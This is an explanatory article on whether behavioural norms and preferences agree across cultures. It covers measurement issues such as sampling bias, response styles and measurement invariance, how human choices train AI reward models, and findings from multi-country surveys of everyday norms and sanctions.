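# Whether Human Preferences and Behavioural Norms Are Consistent Across Cultures

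## What it means for judgements to be consistent across cultures

People in every society approve of some acts, disapprove of others, and rank outcomes as better or worse. Researchers who work on cross-cultural consistency study how far these judgements agree across societies. A society here means the population that a study samples, which is usually a country but sometimes a village or an ethnic group. For a long time, most of the evidence came from anthropologists who described one people at a time. In the second half of the twentieth century, psychologists and political scientists began to put the same questions to many populations at once, and programmes such as the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey now repeat their questionnaires every few years. Developers now also train AI systems on records of human judgement, so if societies disagree, it matters whose judgements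 they record.

Judgements can be consistent across cultures in several senses, and a study that establishes one can leave the others unresolved. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature arises because researchers measured different things.

### Preferences, norms, values and behaviour

A preference is a person's ranking of options, which researchers learn by asking the person or watching them choose. A norm is a society's shared view of what conduct people approve or disapprove of in a given situation. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 90 societies, describes norms as informal, widely shared rules, distinct from formal laws. Because approval depends so much on the situation, the natural unit of study is a situated behaviour, meaning one behaviour in one situation. Laughing in a library and laughing at a party are therefore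 separate items. Behaviour is what people actually do. A value is a broad priority, such as freedom or tradition, that bears on many judgements.

What people like, what they think is right and what they do can easily differ. A commuter may enjoy singing, think it wrong to sing on a bus, and sing on the bus anyway. Whole societies show similar gaps. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, recount a finding that Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals" and less likely to value "humility". Few observers of daily life in Singapore and the United States would have guessed either result. One explanation is that people value what they feel they lack. If so, a survey of values could give the opposite result from a survey of conduct.

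The same paper gives an example from within one country. Americans in the South and the North differ only weakly in the attitudes to physical aggression they report, but archival records, field studies and physiological measurements show larger differences. The attitude data alone would make the two regions look consistent. People can agree on a norm but differ in how often they follow it, and they can share a value but disagree about what it requires in a library or at a funeral. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for consistency in values, norms, judgements about particular situations, and behaviour.

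### Same order, same level, same spread

Suppose that people rate behaviours on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), with zero separating disapproval from approval. Two invented societies, A and B, rate four behaviours in the same situation, and B rates each one 0.6 lower than A does.

| Behaviour | Society A | Society B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 1.5 | 0.9 | Acceptable in both |
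| Eating | 0.3 | −0.3 | Acceptable in A, unacceptable in B |
| Singing | −0.8 | −1.4 | Unacceptable in both |
| Cursing | −1.8 | −2.4 | Unacceptable in both |

Both societies put the behaviours in the same order, so their rank agreement is perfect. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is also exactly 1, because subtracting a constant from one column doesn't change the correlation. But a visitor from A who eats in B still gives offence. The societies differ by 0.6 in how permissive they are overall. This level difference reverses the verdict only for behaviours close to the dividing line at zero, and talking and cursing are too far from it to be affected.

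Two societies can also have the same average rating but rank the behaviours differently. A third society might rate cursing 1.5, singing 0.3, eating −0.8 and talking −1.8. Its average is −0.2, the same as society A's, but its ranking is the reverse of society A's. A comparison of overall permissiveness would find no difference between the two.

Which kind of consistency matters depends on how the judgements are used. Someone choosing the less objectionable of two acts needs cultures only to rank the acts in the same order, while someone deciding whether an act is acceptable also needs them to rate it at a similar level.

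The remaining relation is spread. Two societies agree in spread when their members disagree among themselves to the same extent. Society A's average rating of 0.3 for eating could arise because 80% of people choose 0.5, the mildest approving answer, and 20% choose −0.5, the mildest disapproving one, or because 56% choose 2.5 and 44% choose −2.5. In the first case, hardly anyone feels strongly. In the second, the society is sharply divided, and it is doubtful whether it has a norm about eating at all, since a norm is a shared view. High correlations between society averages don't show that societies agree in spread, because averaging removes the disagreement between individuals.

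### How much of the variation lies between societies

One number compares the disagreement between societies with the disagreement inside them. The between-society share is the variance of the society averages divided by the total variance among individuals:

between-society share = between-society variance ÷ (between-society variance + within-society variance)

A share of 0% means that every society has the same average, while 100% means that everyone within a society gives the same answer and answers differ only between societies.

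Culture can still matter when differences between societies account for only 10% of the variance in judgements. If the total variance is 1, the between-society variance is 0.1, so the standard deviation of society averages is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. The within-society variance is 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.95. If one society is one between-society standard deviation above the average society and another is one below, their averages are about 0.63 apart. That gap is about two thirds of the standard deviation among people within each society.

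If opinions follow a normal distribution within each society, the difference between a random person from the higher-scoring society and one from the lower-scoring society has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.41 (the square root of 2), measured in within-society standard deviations. The person from the higher-scoring society therefore scores higher in about 68% of such pairs.

A difference between two societies' averages matters more when a decision depends on a threshold. If the line between approval and disapproval falls halfway between the averages, about 63% of people approve in the society with the higher average and about 37% in the other, so most people approve in one and disapprove in the other. The ratio is larger far from the centre. About 2% of people in the society with the lower average are more than two standard deviations above that average, compared with about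 9% of people in the other society who are above the same point.

Nationality is still not a good guide to an individual. In the same example, the person from the lower-scoring society scores higher in nearly a third of pairs. The share of variance that lies between societies also depends on how well a study measures the judgement and which societies it includes. Careless or random answers add to the variance within societies, so a single noisy question yields a lower share than a well-built scale on the same subject. A sample of similar countries will produce a small share almost by construction.

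### Who answers the questions

That last weakness is common throughout experimental psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, call typical research subjects WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cite a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses. They estimate that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in research as a random person from outside the West.

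"The Weirdest People in the World?" argues that people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are frequent outliers. The review covers fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, and even vision: populations differ in their susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Agreement among students in Boston, Berlin and Sydney is therefore weak evidence that people everywhere would agree.

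Henrich and his co-authors expect people in all societies to share a great deal, though readers often take their paper as a case against human universals. They complain that the data cannot yet separate what is shared from what is local. They left personal values out of their review because psychologists already expect those to vary. Their argument is about how far one may generalise, and it does not estimate how much societies agree.

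### What respondents understand, and how they use a scale

Even with better sampling, people in different places may not be answering the same question. Translation is the most obvious risk. If the local word for "eat" suggests a full meal rather than a snack, ratings of eating on a bus will fall in that society alone, and its ranking of behaviours may differ from other societies' even though its norms do not. Researchers guard against this with back-translation, in which a second translator turns the questionnaire back into the original language and the team compares the two versions. But people may still interpret an accurately translated task differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied to the WEIRD critique by suggesting that the varied results of economic games may reflect different interpretations of the situation, without any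 deep difference in psychology.

People also have answering habits that have little to do with the question. In some populations respondents favour the middle of a scale. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, mention two more habits: acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, and social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks good. These habits affect the three kinds of consistency differently. If everyone in a society gives ratings half as far from zero as their real views, the order of behaviours and the verdicts stay the same, but the spread shrinks by half. If everyone rates every behaviour 0.6 lower than they feel, the order stays the same but the level drops by 0.6. Society B in the table above could be such a case. Its ratings fit a strict society equally as well as a society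 that has the same norms as A but whose members rate behaviours lower on questionnaires than they feel.

A subtler problem is the reference-group effect, Heine and colleagues' term for people's tendency to judge themselves against those around them. They illustrate it with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels a little tall in a society where men average 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels a little short where the average is 6 feet. If a survey asks both men whether they are tall, the shorter man is more likely to say yes. The distortion grows with the real difference between the societies.

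Their evidence concerned individualism and collectivism, or whether people put personal or group goals first. Of 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans, 42 went in the direction the standard theory predicts and 34 went the other way, which is no better than chance. Yet when they asked 14 academic specialists on Japan about 23 statements from a widely used questionnaire, the balance of expert opinion matched the theory on every statement. In a further experiment, Canadians who had taught in Japan and Japanese students in Canada rated themselves in explicit comparison with one nation or the other, and the expected difference widened. The experts may share a stereotype, and telling people to compare themselves with "most Japanese" may prompt them to apply it. Other scholars hold that the questionnaires were accurate and that the collectivist picture of Japan is outdated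 or was never true.

*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a recent study, directly challenges the premise that people rate themselves against their compatriots. It uses two large international surveys to compare people's ratings of their own social status with national wealth. If people compared themselves only with compatriots, the two should be unrelated, but people in richer countries rated themselves markedly higher. This rules out a strong version of the effect, in which self-ratings carry no information beyond local standing. *How are personality judgments made* defends something close to that version for personality scales. The survey finding does not rule out a partial effect, which is all that Heine and his colleagues claimed when they allowed that answers also rest on introspection. Income is also unusually easy to compare across borders, unlike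 politeness or independence.

Local standards distort norm ratings less than self-descriptions, because the local standard of propriety is what the researcher wants to record. But "extremely inappropriate" may still mean something different where people seldom see a norm broken than where they see it broken daily. This again makes comparisons of rating levels more doubtful than comparisons of how cultures rank behaviours.

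### Measurement invariance

Statisticians have a formal test for some of these problems. Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each society. The usual model treats each answer as the product of a hidden trait:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait might be permissiveness or concern for equality. A question's loading measures how strongly answers to it depend on the trait. Its intercept is the expected answer from a person who scores zero on the trait. Invariance has three levels, each of which adds a requirement to the previous one.

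| Level | What must match across societies | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions belong to the same trait | Only the general pattern of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

Researchers test the levels in order and typically stop at the first failure, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* explains. The mistranslated question about eating shows why the last level matters. If two societies were equally permissive, and answers to the question rose equally with permissiveness in both, the word for a full meal could still lower the question's intercept in one of them. Metric invariance would then hold but scalar invariance would fail, and comparing averages would show a difference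 in permissiveness that does not exist.

Full scalar invariance is rare in practice. Zercher and colleagues tested three questions about universalism, which means valuing equal treatment, understanding of others and care for nature. Their data covered 173,071 respondents in 15 European countries over six rounds of the European Social Survey, giving 90 groups, one per country and round. The traditional test, which requires exactly equal loadings and intercepts, supported comparing averages among only 37 groups. A looser method that tolerates small differences raised the number to 73. These are neighbouring countries with a long-running professional survey, so a questionnaire that spans continents will probably do worse.

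Most psychologists do not test whether a measure works the same way in the groups they compare. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) examined 929 comparisons between groups and found that only 4% had been tested for invariance. In 174 tests run for the paper, 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed at every level. The comparisons included groups from ordinary experiments, so these figures describe psychology as a whole and don't estimate the rates for cross-cultural research.

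Researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test should count against a comparison. Welzel and colleagues, in *Non-invariance*, argue that such failures are inconclusive about differences in meaning and do little harm to the links between national scores and other variables. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that their argument rests on statistical and conceptual mistakes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the strict standard to concerns about fairness to individuals when the stakes are high, and propose another way to validate comparisons between groups. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a critical commentary on their article, agrees that invariance should no longer be a precondition for comparing groups, but doubts how much a correlation between country scores and outside indices can prove.

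In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) compared simple country averages with scores from a model that adjusts for imperfect invariance, using answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. The two were practically indistinguishable, though the simple averages can make estimates look more certain than they are. This supports using simple averages to roughly rank European countries on trust, but it doesn't show that they would be adequate for comparing moral judgements across five continents.

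Passing the test does not guarantee that scores are comparable either, as Bratt also insists. If people in society B marked everything 0.6 lower purely out of habit, and all the questions had equal loadings, their data would look exactly like those of a society with less of the trait. No test of invariance could distinguish the two cases. That would require outside evidence, such as records of what people do when someone eats on the bus.

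### Individualizing and binding concerns

Much of the research on why societies differ uses the terms of moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement grows out of a small set of intuitive concerns. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) used five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some later versions added liberty. Care, fairness and liberty are called individualizing concerns because they protect persons, while loyalty, authority and purity are called binding concerns because they hold groups together. People who put different concerns first should rank behaviours differently. For example, a loud telephone call on a bus disturbs other passengers, while a long kiss disturbs nobody but strikes some as indecent. People who put individualizing concerns first should think the call worse, and people who put binding concerns first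 should think the kiss worse.

Researchers can find out which of the two kinds of concern a society gives more weight to by asking about cases where they conflict. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* asked people, for example, what is right when someone must either cause another person pain or be disloyal to their own kin.

The list of moral foundations is less settled than its wide use suggests. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), with data from 25 populations, splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for the original five across 30 societies, but the loadings of individual questions differed between WEIRD and other cultures. In the terms of the table above, the pattern held but metric invariance did not, so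 these results are not enough to rank those societies by their average concern for purity or care.

### How human choices train a reward model

Human judgements reach AI systems largely through choices. Developers assemble a preference dataset, which contains prompts, candidate answers and a record of which answer each person chose. For instance, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) gathered 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. In the standard method, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer to the second: 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if the first is one unit higher, and about 88% if it is two units higher. Training compares these predictions with the recorded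 choices and adjusts the model until the answers people chose tend to score higher. The model can then score new answers, and developers use those scores to steer a language model towards answers that people would probably choose. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing. Choices alone therefore train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, but not whether they would accept either. If the record also omits who chose what, two societies with opposite preferences can produce the same zero gap as people who have no preference.

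## Ratings of everyday behaviour in 90 societies

Unlike choices between two answers, ratings of single acts show whether people find each act acceptable. Psychologists have collected such ratings of everyday conduct for half a century. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) had 52 undergraduates rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 15 situations. The behaviours, which included eating, belching and arguing, came from diaries that students had kept for a day. The ratings varied mostly between behaviours and between situations, and much less between raters.

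A behaviour's average rating across all situations in the grid shows how acceptable it is in general, and a situation's average rating across all behaviours shows how much freedom people have in it. A low average for a situation means high "situational constraint". Price and Bouffard's students thought few behaviours were appropriate in church or at a job interview, and many were appropriate in a park or in their own rooms.

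### Tight and loose cultures

In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand's team applied this method in 33 nations. Tight cultures have many strong norms and tolerate little deviance, while loose cultures have weaker norms and tolerate more. Between 2000 and 2003, the team surveyed 6,823 people, about half of them students. Participants rated how far they agreed with six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1, Japan at 8.6 and Norway at 9.5.

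The same participants rated 12 behaviours in 15 situations, 180 combinations in all. Nations with higher tightness scores also had higher situational constraint, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of that correlation may come from how the team adjusted the answers. To offset differences in answering habits, they subtracted each participant's average answer across the whole survey from each of their answers. The 180 behaviour ratings made up most of the survey, so rating behaviours as less appropriate lowered a participant's average and tended to raise their tightness score. However, Gelfand and her colleagues report that unadjusted answers gave much the same results.

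The between-society share was 13% for tightness and 31% for situational constraint. With a share of 31%, a random person from a society one standard deviation stricter than average will be stricter than a random person from a society one standard deviation more lenient than average in about 83% of pairs, compared with 68% when the share is 10%. The 31% share is so high partly because each person's score averages 180 ratings, which removes most of the random error in single answers. For individual situations, the share ranged from 9% to 36%. Societies therefore differ considerably in overall strictness, whether or not they agree on which acts are worse.

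Gelfand and her colleagues explain tightness as a response to threat, arguing that societies that have faced crowding, invasion, scarcity or disease need strong norms to coordinate and survive. After adjusting for national wealth, they found that tightness correlated with population density in the year 1500 (0.77), with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0.41) and with the historical prevalence of disease (0.36). These correlations cover a few dozen nations at most, and the significance level reported for population density in 1500 would fit a sample of only about ten. The researchers also accept that causation probably runs in both directions.

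### How the Global Study worked

Twenty years after that fieldwork, Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and nearly 150 collaborators extended the grid to 90 societies. They describe this survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Other researchers have since tested language models on its ratings. The survey ran from July 2023 to May 2024 and included 25,422 adults. Local collaborators recruited them by email, through social media and through survey companies, and offered some of them money, vouchers or course credit. Nearly everyone answered online, but interviewers questioned some participants in Mauritius and Benin in person.

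The team kept Gelfand's 12 behaviours: arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining and eating. It added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The ten situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party. Participants rated all 150 combinations of behaviour and situation on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the team coded from −2.5 to 2.5.

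Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 situated behaviours, because rating all of them would have been tiring. Each situated behaviour received about 5,560 ratings worldwide, but an average of only 54 from each society, and in at least one case a society provided a single rating. The worldwide averages are therefore very precise, but some of the figures for individual societies are imprecise.

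The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and set a deadline of 28 February 2024. The main results come from the sample that met this plan, which contained 17,288 people in 71 societies. The researchers repeated the analysis with all 25,422 participants, and with only the 15,599 who passed a check on whether they were reading the questions. Nearly two in five participants failed that check, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies, but the main findings about differences between societies were similar in all three samples.

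### A shared order

The researchers arranged the average ratings in a grid, with societies as rows and situated behaviours as columns, and sorted the columns by their worldwide averages. The ratings rise in roughly the same order across societies. Shouting in anger and cursing rank low almost everywhere, while talking and eating rank high. People have the least freedom at job interviews and funerals and the most in parks and at parties. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that ratings of different behaviours within one society varied much more than ratings of the same behaviour across societies. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Eriksson calls this consistency the most striking result. His example is listening to music on headphones,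 which people all over the world think wrong at a funeral and fine in the street.

People could rank acts in the same order for different reasons, so the team also asked what was wrong with each act. Participants chose whether someone who disapproved of the act would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. They could also answer that nobody would disapprove, or that the main problem was something else. People generally considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies senseless.

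The team then split the societies into two halves by individualistic morality, meaning the priority that people give to individualizing over binding concerns. For each of the 150 situated behaviours, it calculated the proportion of people in each half who chose each problem. People in the two halves saw much the same faults in the same behaviours, with the proportions correlating at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

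These perceived faults also predict the ratings well. The more vulgar and inconsiderate people thought a behaviour in general, the less appropriate they rated it across situations (a correlation of −0.85). They rated a given behaviour lower in situations where it seemed more inconsiderate and senseless (−0.95). Only 9% of the variation in vulgarity depended on the situation, since behaviours such as cursing are coarse anywhere. Inconsiderateness depended more on the situation, as laughing disturbs people in a library but not in a park. The situation accounted for 60% of the variation in inconsiderateness and 79% of the variation in lack of sense.

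The three high correlations compare two large pools of societies, which is a weaker test than comparing individual societies. A society with unusual ideas about crying at funerals would hardly affect its pool's average. Each situated behaviour received only about 326 answers on this question worldwide, too few to show what people in any one country thought. The choice of answers was also limited, so someone who objected to an act as disrespectful to elders or offensive to God had to choose the nearest of the three faults or "other".

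### Who took part and what they rated

The participants were young, with a mean age of 27.3. At least 55% were students, and student status was unknown for another 21.5%. Students in Lagos and Stockholm may have more in common than a Nigerian farmer and a Swedish office worker, so this sample could make societies look more alike than they are.

The researchers checked their samples against surveys that represent whole populations. In 61 societies, average acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with the survey results, and average strength of religious belief correlated at 0.81. Students and non-students barely differed in individualistic morality. The order of societies in the samples is therefore roughly right for values and religion. But the representative surveys had no questions about behaviours such as singing on buses, so these checks do not directly test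 the ratings of behaviour. The correlations would also be just as high if every sample were more liberal than its country by the same amount.

Better evidence about ratings comes from *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023), which asked 555 people about 37 behaviours. Average ratings correlated at between 0.97 and 0.99 when men were compared with women, younger with older people, graduates with non-graduates, and liberals with conservatives. If groups within other countries agree this closely, a student sample will get the order of behaviours about right. Nobody has shown that they do, and students' ratings may differ much more from villagers' in a country where few people attend university.

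The agreement probably depends more on the choice of behaviours than on the choice of participants. Gelfand's team began with 34 behaviours and 35 situations and had focus groups in every nation discuss them. The team kept only those that people could translate, found relevant and understood in the same way everywhere. It had already dropped behaviours that are physically impossible in some settings, such as running on a bus. This screening was sensible because a comparison needs a common question, but it also removed many of the things cultures are likely to disagree about most. The list contains no food taboos, rules of dress, or forms of address for elders or in-laws.

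Whether people approve of an act also depends on who does it. Many people who accept a kiss between a married couple would object to the same kiss between two men or two unmarried teenagers. The Global Study asked about some features of actors and bystanders, including the actor's gender, but the researchers left those answers for a later publication. They also acknowledge that they did not study settings where rank or group membership matters, where concerns about authority and loyalty should count for more.

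A wide range of items also raises correlations. When a list runs from shouting at a job interview to talking in a park, two societies can disagree about dozens of cases in the middle and still rank the items very similarly overall. The same societies would have looked less alike if the list had contained only acts that some people defend and others condemn.

Local ethics rules kept some questions out of the survey in two countries. Participants in Saudi Arabia did not rate kissing. Those in Kuwait did not rate kissing or flirting, and were not asked about breaking a religious rule or a strong social tradition. The team left both countries out of its main sample and estimated their missing answers about values from other answers. Two countries out of 90 hardly change a worldwide average, but the missing ratings are for acts that local reviewers thought too sensitive to ask about, and people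 are likely to disagree about such acts.

There is therefore good evidence for the shared order when unspecified people do familiar things in ordinary public settings. Extending it to all of social life would be a mistake. Strimling comes close to doing this in Mälardalen University's announcement, where he speaks of a deep commonality in how people view right and wrong in everyday life.

### Permissiveness, vulgarity and harm to others

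Ratings differ less between societies than between acts, but the differences between societies follow a pattern. The researchers expected people in societies with a more individualistic morality to be more permissive overall, because they value liberty. They also expected these people to be especially tolerant of vulgar acts, because they care less about purity, and less tolerant of acts that disturb others, because they care more about harm.

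They tested this with a regression on 547,170 ratings. The model predicts each rating from the individualistic morality of the rater's society, how vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless people worldwide find the act, and the interactions between the two. These interactions show whether a fault counts for more in some societies than in others. The model also controls for each participant's age, gender and moral priorities.

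| Predictor | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Individualistic morality of the society | +0.28 | More permissive overall |
| Combined with vulgarity of the behaviour | +0.04 | Slightly more tolerant still of vulgar behaviours |
| Combined with inconsiderateness of the behaviour | −0.09 | Less of the extra tolerance for inconsiderate behaviours |
| Combined with inconsiderateness in the particular situation | −0.10 | Less of it for acts that disturb others in that setting |
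| Combined with lack of sense in the particular situation | −0.07 | Less of it for acts that seem odd in that setting |

Scores for individualistic morality ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, a gap of 3.2 points. For an act with average scores on every fault, the model predicts that Swedes will give a rating about 0.9 higher than Ethiopians (3.2 × 0.28). This difference is almost one step on the six-step scale, enough to put an act near the dividing line on opposite sides of it in the two countries. Most pairs of societies differ much less. Individualistic morality alone accounted for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness among the 71 societies.

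The remaining coefficients change this gap depending on what is wrong with the act. The paper's standardised results imply that one unit of each fault is about one standard deviation. For an act one unit more vulgar than average, the gap between Sweden and Ethiopia grows only from 0.9 to about 1.0. For an act one unit more inconsiderate than average, both in general and in its setting, it shrinks to about 0.3. At two units, the model predicts that Swedes will be stricter than Ethiopians by about 0.3. Inconsiderateness thus affects the differences between societies much more than vulgarity does. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports, for example, that societies that are stricter about talking at the movies are more relaxed about laughing in the park.

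This is a modest failure of rank agreement. A person moving from Sweden to Ethiopia should expect stricter judgements of most acts but might find people more forgiving of some disturbances.

The way people answer surveys could produce part of this pattern. Random answers pull a society's averages towards the middle of the scale, which makes clearly inappropriate acts look milder. If less individualistic societies had more careless respondents, their people would seem more tolerant of inconsiderate and senseless acts than they really are. Two results count against this explanation. The pattern remained when the team removed everyone who failed the attention check. Careless answers would also have made vulgar acts look milder in those societies, but the coefficient for vulgarity is in the opposite direction. However, if people in some societies tend to avoid the ends of the scale, an attention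 check would not detect it, and this habit could still explain some of the effect of inconsiderateness.

The measure of individualistic morality consists of nine dilemmas, some of which worked differently in different societies, so it did not achieve full measurement invariance. The team used scores that partly correct for this and advises caution in comparing societies. The scores correlated at 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at −0.83 with strength of religious belief. These correlations make the ranking of societies more credible, but they also make it hard to tell whether individualistic morality, sexual liberalism or weak religion is the trait that matters. National income does not explain the results, which stayed much the same when the team controlled for it and for the geographic and linguistic closeness of societies.

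The effect of senselessness has a simpler explanation, which is that people in more individualistic societies were more inclined to disapprove of uncommon acts. When the researchers controlled for how common each act was, the coefficient for lack of sense fell from −0.07 to −0.01. People in these societies may rely less on tradition or religion to judge what is proper, and more on what others usually do.

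### Changes over twenty years

The Global Study took all ten of its situations and 12 behaviours from Gelfand's survey, so the team could compare 120 situated behaviours across two decades. The surveys share 26 societies, 22 of which belong to the preregistered sample. The main analysis and the figures below cover those 22, while the analyses of the wider samples cover all 26.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose (of 22) |
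|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |

Crying became more acceptable in every society, and flirting became less acceptable in 18 of the 22. For some acts, these shifts are real changes in judgement, but the order of the 120 situated behaviours stayed almost the same. The overall trend in the paper's title is tiny. After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers estimate that ratings rose by 0.03 on a scale spanning five points. The changes in specific behaviours are more informative. People came to accept some quiet, solitary acts and grew less tolerant of flirting and arguing.

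The changes followed a common trend, though individual societies often departed from it. The team reports a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.94 for the pattern of change, where 1 is the maximum. But this coefficient rises with the number of societies, and with 22 of them, 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.4 between the changes in any two. The common trend could also come from a change in method. Participants in the older survey rated every combination, while those in the newer one rated a selection, and any effect of that difference would appear in all 22 societies.

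The researchers assumed that moral values worldwide were becoming more individualistic, so they predicted that norms everywhere would shift towards those of more individualistic societies. As predicted, ratings of inconsiderate behaviours fell relative to others. But ratings of vulgar behaviours also fell relative to others, when the researchers had expected them to rise. They suggest that people may now see public vulgarity as harmful because it offends others. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it fits one of their examples less well than the other. They say people now judge both flirting and cursing more strictly, but the average rating of cursing rose slightly.

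Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova made a longer-term comparison for the United States, setting their 2023 ratings beside those that Price and Bouffard published in 1974. Most of the 14 behaviours they could compare had become less acceptable. Ratings fell furthest for fighting and arguing, and tended to fall most for behaviours that people considered loud, aggressive or taking up space. The comparison covers few behaviours, and the 1974 raters were all students while those of 2023 were not. Still, people became less tolerant of arguing in both this comparison and the shorter one.

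### What to do when someone breaks a norm

People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about what a bystander should do. Economists have studied this by letting participants pay real money to punish one another, but people have other ways to respond in daily life. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people, four fifths of them students, about ten scenarios. One showed someone depleting a shared resource. Four described acts that Gelfand's survey had found widely inappropriate, such as singing in a library. The other five described possible overreactions, such as a man attacking someone for insulting his mother. For each scenario, participants rated the act and four responses to it: making an angry remark, avoiding the person in future (ostracism), talking about the person to someone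 else (gossip), and doing nothing.

Almost everywhere, the worse people thought an act was, the more acceptable they found it to confront, gossip about or avoid the person who did it, and the less acceptable they found it to do nothing. Within countries, the average correlation between the rating of the act and the rating of the response was −0.77 for angry remarks, −0.67 for gossip, −0.39 for ostracism and +0.57 for doing nothing. The kind of violation mattered little. In countries where people approved of angry remarks to someone who depleted a shared resource, they also tended to approve of them for someone who sang in a library.

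Societies largely agree about which acts are wrong, but they rank the responses to those acts differently. On a scale from 0 to 5, the worldwide average ratings were 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for an angry remark, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for ostracism. An angry remark was rated highest in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the most acceptable way of showing disapproval, and in Thailand it was ostracism.

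Countries where people were more accepting of physical confrontation were also more accepting of ostracism (a correlation of 0.56) and less accepting of gossip (−0.72). The researchers had adjusted the ratings so that every participant had the same average. This lowers such correlations, so the true correlation between gossip and physical confrontation is probably somewhat weaker than −0.72. People in richer countries were less accepting of physical confrontation (−0.67 with median income) and more accepting of gossip (0.58). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip may replace harsher sanctions as countries grow richer, though a survey taken at one time cannot show this.

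Tighter countries were more accepting of physical confrontation (0.50), but not of angry remarks (−0.05), so people in stricter cultures do not favour every sanction more strongly. There is also little evidence that threat makes people punitive. The number of threats that participants saw facing their society, such as conflict, disease or lack of food, had almost no relation to their acceptance of physical confrontation (0.12), although countries with more disease in the past accepted it more (0.47).

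The scenarios were hypothetical, but Eriksson and colleagues also asked people how often they confront, avoid or gossip about someone who behaves badly. In countries where people rated a sanction as more acceptable, they also reported using it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. Most participants lived in cities with universities, so the results may not hold in the countryside.

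## Surveys of values and economic preferences

The studies of everyday norms relied mainly on students, and nearly all their items concerned ordinary public life. National values surveys are broader in both respects, since researchers sample whole populations and ask about divorce, abortion and other contested conduct.

### How the values surveys sample and ask

The World Values Survey began in 1981, and its seventh wave of interviews took place between 2017 and 2022. A sister programme, the European Values Study, uses many of the same questions, and the two publish a joint dataset. For the seventh wave, the World Values Survey required an effective sample of 1,200 adults in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller countries, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. The effective sample is smaller than the number of interviews when some interviews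 add little new information, for example because several respondents live in the same village. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than required, as did eight countries in the European study, according to the EVS/WVS documentation.

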